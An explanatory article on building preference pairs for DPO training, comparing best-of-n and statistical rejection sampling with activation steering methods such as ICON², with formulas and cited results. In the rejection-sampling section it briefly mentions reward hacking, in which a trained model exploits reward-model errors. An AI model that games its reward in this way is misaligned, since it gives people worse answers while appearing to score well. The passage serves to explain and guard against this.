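# Generating preference data for language models by steering instead of repeated sampling

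## What preference data is and how it is used

Preference data is a set of comparisons used to train language models. Each item, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response is better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use this data late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, more honest or safer.

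Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" One response is "Ten to twelve minutes once the water boils. Then put the egg in cold water so that it stops cooking." Another is "It depends on the egg. Boil it until it is done." Most people would prefer the first, so it becomes the chosen response. It is more useful, but it is also nearly twice as long, adds a tip the user did not ask for, and does not hedge. The pair does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

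### How one model writes two different responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the step repeats with the new token added to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 tokens, the full response would have a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Even when each token is highly probable, then, a model rarely writes the same long answer twice, and one early difference ("Ten" instead of "It") changes the context for everything that follows. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. Under greedy decoding, the program always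 takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time.

Samples differ in quality as well as wording. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, scored 400 responses to each of two prompts and found that the scores formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scored of n samples, and rejection sampling discards samples that score too low or fail a test. Both methods depend on these differences in quality.

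The scores come from a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), developers usually start from a copy of the instruction-tuned language model and add a last layer that outputs one number. They then train it on preference pairs, commonly with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The formula sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

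Only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful, since adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the model's predictions. The model estimates the preferences of whoever labelled its training pairs, and it can be wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on.

### The DPO loss

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on preference pairs. They then have the policy model (the language model in training) write new responses and adjust it to raise the reward model's scores for those responses, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy model without a reward model.

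Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the RLHF objective itself. The policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form: it gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β sets the price of drifting. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy, as β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in a Bradley-Terry comparison. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to lower:

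loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x) ) − ln( π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x) ) ] )

In this formula, x is the prompt, c is the chosen response and r is the rejected one. π(c|x) is the probability the current policy model gives the chosen response, and π_ref(c|x) is the probability the reference model gives it. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy model from before preference training. Each logarithm is a log-probability ratio, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Practitioners often choose a β between 0.03 and 0.1, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

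At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-probability ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy model is then about 7.4 times (e²) as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about 0.37 times (e⁻¹) as likely to write the rejected one. The bracket equals 2 − (−1) = 3, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −ln σ(0.3) = −ln 0.574, or about 0.55.

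Each training step pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Rafailov and colleagues show that a weight scales both pushes, and that it is larger the worse the model orders the pair. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to σ(−0.3), about 0.43, and it keeps shrinking as the gap widens. They report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

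The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, although with the first pair both responses have become less likely. This can happen because both pushes act on the same model, and the push against the rejected response can also make a similar chosen response less likely. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the policy model writes the chosen kind of response more often.

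### The model learns whatever separates the two responses

The formula contains the probabilities of two whole texts and does not identify the feature that made the chosen response better. In a large dataset, differences whose direction varies from pair to pair tend to cancel, while differences in a consistent direction add up. If the chosen responses are usually both more accurate and longer, training favours length as well as accuracy.

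Pan and colleagues express this as a formula, using the simplifying assumption that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss then multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by (p_chosen/p_rejected)^(1/β) and rescales the results, where p_chosen and p_rejected are the response's probabilities among the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response only twice as common among the chosen has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. Practical training runs may stop well short of that minimum, but they still shift the model toward responses that are more common among the chosen, whatever the difference between the two sets.

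In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the difference between chosen and rejected responses. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected response had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, as it turned nearly every word into a heading. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed (6.1). Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the three-heading responses, lowered the average to 4.4.

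No response in the training data had anywhere near 81 headings, so the model must have extrapolated from the difference between the paired responses. The setting is artificial because the researchers made one feature differ in every pair, whereas natural pairs differ in many ways. The result still seems to be the clearest evidence that DPO can amplify a trait nobody wanted. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, cite this kind of risk to explain why developers commonly draw both responses from the same model, under the same instructions and sampling settings.

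Researchers disagree about how much the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters compared with the quality of the chosen response. Pan and colleagues ranked responses with a reward model, then varied the quality of one response in the pair while keeping the other fixed. They measured the effect on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. Their measure was the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long answers. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they kept the best response as the chosen one and changed the rejected one. They conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters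 most.

Geng and colleagues conclude nearly the reverse, that the size of the difference between the two responses matters most once the chosen response is not much worse than what the model already writes. The findings may differ partly because Pan and colleagues raised the chosen responses to a much higher standard than Geng and colleagues set out to use. Any method of making pairs has to account for both how good the better response is and exactly how it differs from the worse one.

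### On-policy data

The responses in a pair can come from the model being trained or from other models, as in many public datasets. On-policy data consists of responses written by the policy model itself or by a very similar model, such as a recent checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in the same training). On-policy data is useful because DPO changes the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, which helps most when they resemble what the model would write. Lowering the probability of a mistake the model never makes achieves little.

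The advantage is not universal, though. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with one round of DPO on either each model's own responses or responses from a public dataset. The same preference model labelled both. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model | Before DPO | After public data | After on-policy data |
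|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (instruction-tuned only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. The order of training also mattered. After a round of training on public data, Zephyr rose from 20.8% to 33.3% with on-policy data, but only to 23.8% with more public data. Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples and only later benefits from good examples of its own. This fits the results, but much of the table could also be explained more simply if a weak model's own samples may not contain a response good enough to learn from.

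That possibility bears directly on steering, which tries to get better and worse responses out of a model than it would ordinarily write.

### Activations and the steering operation

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 36 layers, and the 14-billion-parameter version has 48. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a long list of numbers) called an activation for each token, which represents the token in its context. The last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token. Activations depend on the prompt, unlike the model's parameters (its weights), which are fixed after training.

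Steering changes the activations while the model writes and leaves the weights alone. The general operation is

h → h + λv

where h is the activation at some layer, v the steering vector and λ the steering strength. A positive λ pushes towards the trait that v represents and a negative λ pushes away from it. If activations had only two numbers, with h = (1.0, 0.5) and v = (0.4, −0.2), then λ = 2 would give (1.8, 0.1) and λ = −2 would give (0.2, 0.9). The remaining layers then process the altered vector as if it were their ordinary input. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect on the output therefore depends on the context as well as on v, and the same push can matter more in one sentence than in another.

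The vector v usually comes from contrasting texts. Researchers run the model on texts that show a trait and on matching texts that lack it or show its opposite, record the activations at one layer, and subtract. The oldest versions need only a single pair of prompts; *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives "Love" and "Hate" as an example. Averaging over many pairs makes the vector less dependent on the accidents of one wording. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes this common recipe as

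v = (1/N) × Σ [ h(text with the trait) − h(matching text without it) ]

with N the number of pairs. Some methods instead run a principal component analysis on the differences, which finds the direction along which they vary most, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes. With any of these recipes the vector can pick up more than the intended trait. If the honest texts are also more formal than the dishonest ones, some formality ends up in v.

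Papers also scale v differently. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales it to length one, whereas the formula above keeps the length that the subtraction produced, so a strength of 2 may steer the model much more in one paper than in another. The same paper shows how to isolate the effect of steering with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so any difference between a steered and an unsteered response comes from λ.

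To make a preference pair, one runs the model on a prompt twice, with a positive λ for the chosen response and a negative λ for the rejected one. This is called single-pass generation because the model writes each response once, with no competing candidates, though it runs through its layers once for every token. A pair takes two generations, or "exactly two generation passes" in the words of Chen and colleagues. Sampling five candidates and keeping the best and the worst takes five generations per pair, plus the scoring.

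Steered responses come from the policy model's own weights, so they are close to on-policy data. They are not strictly on-policy because steering changes the token probabilities, and strong enough steering can produce text that the unsteered model would hardly ever write.

### Three ways to make a pair

To make a preference pair, developers can sample several responses and have a reward model or judge select two of them. They can also steer the model towards a good response and then towards a bad one, or create the contrast by putting opposing instructions in the prompt, revising a first draft, or pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. When developers select from samples, they label the responses after generating them, based on a score. With steering and most of the other methods, they decide in advance which response will be labelled better, so without a check there is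 no guarantee that it is.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need, how good a model trained on their pairs is, and whether that model learns quality or a surface feature correlated with it. Steering may also make responses incoherent, or too similar to one another when thousands are pushed in the same direction.

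## The case for sampling many responses and selecting among them

When a developer samples five responses to one prompt from the same model, with the same instructions and temperature, the responses differ only by chance until someone scores them. Any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, such as in length or formality, must therefore come from the selection. Steering and opposing prompts can also introduce such differences during generation, because they treat the two responses differently from the first token.

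The judge can also add information that the policy model lacks. A reward model may be larger than the policy model or trained on human comparisons that the policy model never saw, and a test can check an answer against a known result. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs for a policy model with 770 million. The reward model was useful but far from perfect, agreeing with the human label on 73% of held-out comparisons for summaries and 70% for assistant dialogues.

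### The pipeline

The version that Xiao and colleagues describe as the conventional one runs as follows.

1. Collect prompts. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset.
2. Sample n responses to each prompt from the policy model, at a temperature high enough for the responses to differ (0.8 in their case). Five is a common choice for n.
3. Score every response with a reward model.
4. For each prompt, label the highest-scored response as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected.
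5. Train the policy model on these pairs with DPO. Some developers then repeat the process with the new model.

The chosen responses are the output of best-of-n, and the rejected ones are the output of its mirror image, worst-of-n.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In papers on language models, "rejection sampling" usually means the filtering already described, and often just best-of-n. In statistics, it means an older procedure that accepts each sample with a probability set so that the accepted samples follow a different distribution from the one that produced them.

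Liu and colleagues applied the statistical procedure to preference data. The distribution they wanted is the one that DPO aims for, with its factor of e^(r/β). To get it, they accept a response of reward r with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. With their setting of β = 0.5, a response half a point below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that is two points below has a chance of about 2%. They drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept eight, and had the reward model label pairs among those.

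The two meanings coincide as β approaches zero, when only the highest-scored response survives, which is best-of-n. When β is very large, the procedure accepts every response regardless of its reward. β therefore reflects how much the developer trusts the reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that always taking the top score invites reward hacking, in which the trained model exploits errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. They report that automatic judges and human raters rated models trained on their pairs above models trained on the original human-labelled pairs or on unfiltered samples. The policy model was tiny by present standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but later researchers who increased n ran into the problem Liu and colleagues had warned about.

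### What more samples buy

If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (not the function σ in the DPO loss), the expected gap between the best and worst of two independent samples is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. For five samples, it is about 2.33σ, roughly twice as much.

Selection also makes high-reward responses more common in the data. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for this shift. It implies that a response at the 90th percentile of reward is about 3.3 times as common among best-of-five outputs as in ordinary sampling, and a median response is about 0.3 times as common. No response can become more than n times as common, so with small n the chosen responses remain texts that the policy model would plausibly write. This is a large part of the appeal of selection.

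The usual measure of the total shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average, over the responses that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of their probability under best-of-n divided by their probability under the base model. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Many papers give its value for best-of-n as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which those papers present as an equality, is an upper bound. Their proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward and that the number of possible responses is finite. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in n tries. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at 1 in 38,000, that limit is about 0.001 for n = 5 and about 2 for n = 200, although most long responses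 are much less probable than 1 in 38,000.

The formula fails badly for a model with only two equally probable answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100. Questions with one-word answers can come close to this case.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that a best-of-n response's win rate against an ordinary sample is at most n/(n + 1), as measured by the reward used to select it. The table combines their two bounds with the expected gap for normally distributed rewards.

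| Samples (n) | Expected gap, best to worst | Highest possible win rate of the best | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 67% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.33σ | 83% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 3.73σ | 95% | 2.05 |
| 100 | 5.02σ | 99% | 3.62 |
| 200 | 5.49σ | 99.5% | 4.30 |

Going from 5 samples to 200 takes 40 times as much compute for generation and makes the gap about 2.4 times as large. Most of the possible improvement in win rate is reached by n = 20. These results are all based on the judge's scores, which are only a proxy for quality.

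### Why the highest and lowest scores stop working

Xiao and colleagues tested whether larger samples train better models. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they instruction-tuned themselves and the developer's own Instruct version. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, when they took the highest- and lowest-scoring of n responses.

| Model | Before DPO | n = 2 | n = 5 |
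|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Five samples gave large gains, especially for the Instruct models, but improvement then stalled. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.9% with 20 samples, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples lowered the training loss. The other models' scores fluctuated or eventually declined.

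To find out which response in the pair was at fault, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. They paired the seven in all 21 possible ways, always treating the higher-scored response as the chosen one, and built a dataset from each kind of pair. They then trained all four models on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models. Choosing the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ gave the best result in most cases.

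They repeated 11 of the combinations for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The length-controlled win rates, in percent, show where the problem lies.

| Rejected response | Highest-scored response chosen | Response at μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

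Performance drops when the rejected response is either nearly as good as the chosen one or the worst of the samples, and is fairly flat between those extremes. Xiao and colleagues call the choice of μ − 2σ crucial, but with 805 test prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the table is weak evidence that μ − 2σ is better than μ − σ or even μ. The drop of about seven points at the minimum is harder to attribute to noise, and the 200-sample experiment also showed a drop there, of five points (48.1% to 43.1%).

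Their explanation is overfitting. The highest and lowest of a large sample are outliers, and the reward gap between them grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n). They argue that once the gap is large, the loss flattens and the training signal fades. This seems incomplete, because the DPO loss depends on the policy model's log-probability ratios, not the reward model's scores. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69, however large its reward gap. The signal can fade only during training, if the model quickly learns to tell the two responses apart. This could happen if the worst of several hundred responses is often broken in some obvious way, such as endless repetition. Making such a response less likely is easy and teaches the model little about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. The low training loss on these pairs is consistent with this account but does not establish it.

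Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the responses nearest to μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, and got 44.1% and 43.6%, close to the result for the minimum. These results add less evidence than they appear to, because both rules probably select the lowest response much of the time. The lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is on average about 2.7σ below the mean.

They recommend using the highest-scored of all n samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scored of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the rejected response as a proxy for μ − 2σ. For normal rewards, the expected minimum of five is only 1.16σ below the mean, but the mismatch probably does little harm because the results vary little in that region. With this recipe, performance rose as n went from 5 to 200 for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Performance rose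 in the same way with a second reward model, then plateaued.

The gain is modest for the amount of extra sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 45.2% with five samples and the conventional rule to 49.1% with 400 samples and a rejected response at μ − 2σ. Earlier work, which Xiao and colleagues quote, reported 48.2% for the same model with DPO and only five samples. Sampling eighty times as many responses therefore added about one to four points. On TruthfulQA (factual questions that tend to lead people into common errors) and GSM8K (school mathematics), 200 samples per prompt did about as well as five.

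### Whether the samples must be the model's own

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, applied the μ − 2σ rule in seven European languages. They sampled 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts per language and scored them with a reward model that was trained only on English preferences, though its underlying language model was multilingual. The policy models were EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter model from the Aya family. To test the value of on-policy data, they also trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by the Aya model, with the procedure otherwise unchanged.

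The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on EuroEval, a suite of language and knowledge tests, after training on all seven languages together.

| Language | Pairs from EuroLLM-9B | Pairs from Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
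| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on on-policy data, and that the source of the responses matters rather than their quality. The table only weakly supports either claim. EuroLLM-9B's own pairs did better than the Aya model's in five languages and worse in two, and the averages differ by about 0.2 points. The comparison also changes the quality and spread of the responses along with their source. The Aya model is a third of the size, and they sampled from it at a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. Its 64 responses to a prompt were probably much more alike, which would leave less contrast to learn from.

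Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence that the rejected response is worth keeping. They also fine-tuned each model on only the highest-scored responses. In the multilingual setting, this lowered the Aya model's average by 7.4 points, while DPO on pairs left it almost unchanged. The same fine-tuning barely changed EuroLLM-9B's average, with a gain of 5.0 points in Italian and losses in four other languages. Some of the losses may come from the fine-tuning learning rate, which was 40 times the rate for DPO.

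Zhang and colleagues also tried generating and scoring new responses during training instead of building the dataset once. On Danish tasks, training on the fixed dataset improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points, while generating responses during training left it within 0.2 points of the starting model. But the second method used 16 samples per prompt instead of 64, and they call the result only suggestive.

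### Yield in practice

Production pipelines sample closer to five responses per prompt than 400. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company made preference data for a family of small models meant for phones and laptops. For each of about 1 million conversations, it sampled five responses from the instruction-tuned model and added the one or two already in the source dataset. A jury of language models scored them all, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair. When scores tied, the model's own response took precedence, to keep the data close to on-policy. Filters then removed low-quality pairs, undesirable behaviour and overlong conversations, leaving about 700,000 pairs.

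That is about 5 million generated responses, or seven for every conversation kept after filtering. The 30% loss comes from all the filters combined, so it does not show how often the five samples lacked a useful contrast. Liquid AI also revised the chosen responses for instruction-following prompts, so those pairs did not come from selection alone.

A stricter test gives a lower yield. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge from phone screenshots taken before and after an action whether the action was a valid step towards the user's goal. They had 880 training inputs with human-checked verdicts. For each input, they sampled five responses at a temperature of 0.8 and paired responses that gave the correct verdict (chosen) with responses that gave the wrong one (rejected), keeping up to two pairs per input. This produced 559 pairs from 4,400 responses, or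 about eight responses per pair.

Since an input could supply two pairs, at least 321 of the 880 inputs supplied none. Some dropped out because of formatting errors or disputed labels, but an input also drops out whenever all its usable responses agree. If a model is right 80% of the time on some input, five independent samples all agree about 33% of the time. At 95%, they all agree about 77% of the time. So the better the model already is on its training prompts, the fewer pairs this method produces. Guo and colleagues also note that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation, yet DPO raises the probability of the whole response.

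### The judge and the cost

When all the samples are equally good, a reward model, unlike a pass-or-fail test, still scores one highest and one lowest, and the difference may be noise. DPO then makes a good response less likely for no reason. When all the samples are bad, the chosen response is only the least bad, though the results of Geng and colleagues suggest that such a pair can still help. A developer can guard against noise by requiring a minimum score gap, but this leaves fewer pairs. Rules stated in units of σ don't provide this protection, because they rescale to the spread of each prompt's scores.

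Errors in the judge's scores carry over directly into the preference pairs. If rewards are normally distributed and half of their variance is random error, on average only half of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is real. A systematic bias is worse because it points the same way in every pair. For example, if a judge's scores are linearly related to length with a correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of five responses will be on average 0.7 standard deviations longer than the lowest-scoring. With 200 responses, the difference grows to 1.6. Selection introduces this length bias even when the sampling has none, and the bias increases with the number of responses.

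Judges also disagree. Zhang and colleagues had two language models compare answers from their tuned Aya model and the original on open-ended prompts. With Qwen3.6 as judge, the tuned model won 61.0% of the length-controlled comparisons in Danish and 55.5% in English. With Magistral, a model from another company, as judge, the tuned model won 49.3% and 47.4%. Magistral may be the worse judge, since it was less accurate on a benchmark of known preferences (78.9% against 90.8% for Qwen3.6). But the reward model that selected the training pairs was built on an earlier Qwen model, so the higher win rates under Qwen3.6 may partly reflect a tendency of both models to favor the same kinds of answers.

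The compute needed to generate and score responses rises in proportion to n. Zhang and colleagues generated 1.28 million responses per language to obtain 20,000 pairs, while single-pass generation would need only 40,000 responses. The difference is much smaller with five samples. Chen and colleagues use five-sample ranking as a baseline for their steering method.

Selection also works only if the policy model has written a good answer for the judge to choose. An answer that the model gives once in a hundred tries will appear in about 5% of sets of five samples, 47% of sets of 64 and 87% of sets of 200.

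## The case for steering the model to write both responses

A sampling pipeline relies on chance to produce both a good response and a bad one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models from Japan, describes a pipeline that samples four responses per prompt and scores them with a large judge model (gpt-oss-120b). The developers broke ties at random and discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Much of this work goes into finding a contrast between responses, because nobody asked the model to produce one.

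Advocates of steering think the developer can produce a contrasting pair of responses directly. If a model behaves differently when told to be honest and when told to be dishonest, its activations must also differ, and steering can exploit that difference. Chen and colleagues, whose method is called ICON², favor steering mainly because it gives the developer control. They argue that existing methods rely on "external randomness", so the developer can't control how far apart two responses are and has to generate extra samples. They also argue that a judge adds complexity without ensuring that the labels match what people prefer, and that ready-made prompt collections may suit the target model poorly.

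If steering works, every prompt yields a pair, whereas more than a third of the inputs in Guo and colleagues' phone-screenshot data yielded none. Steering might also produce responses that sampling would rarely find. Best-of-five sampling can make a response at most five times as common, but steering has no such limit because it acts on every token. If it made each token of a 200-token response 2% more probable, the whole response would become more than 50 times as probable. The effect of steering in the wrong direction would compound in the same way, so the results depend heavily on what the direction represents.

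### Where the idea comes from

The approach grew out of representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activation across a whole layer instead of tracing individual neurons. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, recorded the activations in both cases, and extracted a direction from the differences. They estimated how honest the model was being by projecting new activations onto such a direction. They also changed the model's behaviour by intervening on its activations, and reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA over the standard evaluation.

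They cautioned that a direction that is good for reading a trait may not be good for controlling it. They also saw it as a drawback that a fixed vector pushes every input the same way. Vectors computed separately for each input, by running it under two opposed prompts, were considerably stronger in their tests but added computation during generation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, extended the idea from single traits to human preferences in general. (This Liu is not the one behind statistical rejection sampling.) Their method, RAHF, starts from existing preference pairs. In one version, they fine-tune one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. They run the same responses through both copies, with a good or bad instruction attached, and take the difference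 v between the activations. They then train a small set of extra weights so that the original model's activations move from h to h + αv with no steering needed. This produces an aligned model without creating new preference pairs.

While RAHF uses preference pairs to obtain a direction, ICON² uses a direction to obtain the pairs and then trains on them with ordinary DPO. Liu, Wang and colleagues argued that a model with only pre-training or simple fine-tuning needs explicit training on human preferences before those preferences can be identified from its activations. ICON² skips this step and relies on prompts alone to bring out the contrast, although Chen and colleagues used policy models with only simple fine-tuning, on UltraChat, a public set of 200,000 dialogues.

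### Step 1: finding the directions

Chen and colleagues divide human preference into four criteria: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a catch-all they call "general". For each criterion they write two opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The honesty prompts are "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant". The harmlessness prompts use "harmless" and "harmful" instead, and the helpfulness prompts use "helpful" and "helpless". The general prompts are longer, and one lists many qualities, such as respectful, truthful and safe, while the other lists their opposites.

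A person specifies what "better" means mainly through these few sentences, so their wording matters. "Helpless" seems an odd choice because it usually describes someone who cannot cope, not someone who gives unhelpful answers.

The extraction uses 1,024 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The model processes each instruction twice, once after the positive prompt and once after the negative one. At every layer, Chen and colleagues record the activation of the last token, which can draw on all the text before it, and subtract:

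v_i = h_i(positive prompt) − h_i(negative prompt)

Both inputs end in the same instruction, so v_i reflects the system prompt and its interaction with that instruction. Each criterion has 1,024 difference vectors per layer, which principal component analysis (PCA) reduces to a single direction, u, the first principal component. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so four criteria give 128 directions.

PCA finds the direction in which the difference vectors vary most, and it normally centres the data first by subtracting the average from every point. If the positive prompt shifts every activation in much the same way, that shared shift is the average, so centring removes it. Only the variation between instructions remains, and this may have more to do with the instructions' topics than with honesty.

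Suppose there are four difference vectors of two numbers each. The first number is 4 in all of them, and the second varies by 1 in either direction.

| Difference | After centring | With every other sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (−4, −1) |
| (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (4, −1) |
| (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−4, 1) |
| **First component** | **(0, 1)** | **(1, 0)** |

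Ordinary centred PCA returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the shift that all four vectors share. When Zou and colleagues extract directions for behaviours such as honesty, they avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference before running PCA. The flipped and unflipped vectors largely cancel in the average, so centring removes little, and the shared shift becomes the main source of spread.

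PCA doesn't determine the sign of the component, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally valid answers. If u pointed towards dishonesty, a positive strength would make the chosen response the less honest one, reversing the labels throughout the dataset. With steering at several layers, the signs could also be right at some layers and wrong at others, and the pushes would partly cancel. To choose the sign, Zou and colleagues project labelled examples onto the component and reverse it if the scores come out in the wrong order. They also scale the differences to a common length before PCA so that a few large ones cannot dominate.

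Chen and colleagues say they follow this methodology, but their equations and pseudocode apply PCA to the plain differences and give no rule for centring or sign. In practice the signs seem to have been correct, because responses written with a positive strength usually scored higher than those written with a negative one. Someone reimplementing ICON² from the equations could still get the signs wrong.

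The choice of token also differs from the earlier work. To capture honesty as a behaviour, Zou and colleagues record activations at each token of a response, reasoning that the model has to engage in the behaviour at each one. Chen and colleagues record activations at a single token before the response begins, then apply the resulting direction to every token of the response. The direction may not have the same effect on those tokens, but judging by the scores, enough of the effect seems to carry over.

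### Step 2: writing and sorting the instructions

ICON² also has the model write its own prompts, using a technique from Magpie, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues. An instruction-tuned model was trained on conversations in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. When the input stops right after that marker, the model writes a plausible user message and then ends it. Chen and colleagues repeated this until they had 1 million English instructions. The technique needs no example instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that methods relying on such examples and on careful prompting produce less varied instructions as the dataset grows.

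They then score each instruction against each criterion. The score is the dot product of the instruction's activation with u, averaged over all layers:

score(instruction, criterion) = average over layers of h · u

The criterion on which an instruction scores highest determines which direction will steer the responses. For example, a question about the model number of Xiaomi's latest phone mainly tests honesty, while a request for sorting code mainly tests helpfulness. Of the 100,000 instructions kept, 98,000 were used for training and 2,000 for validation.

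The score may not measure what an instruction would teach. A dot product depends on the lengths of both vectors as well as the angle between them. Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so those layers probably dominate the average. If one criterion's direction gives high dot products for nearly all instructions, that criterion will also score highest too often. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for either effect. In their tests, the filter still raised the win rate by about one point over random selection. It helped a sampling pipeline by a similar amount, so its benefits shouldn't count as evidence for steering.

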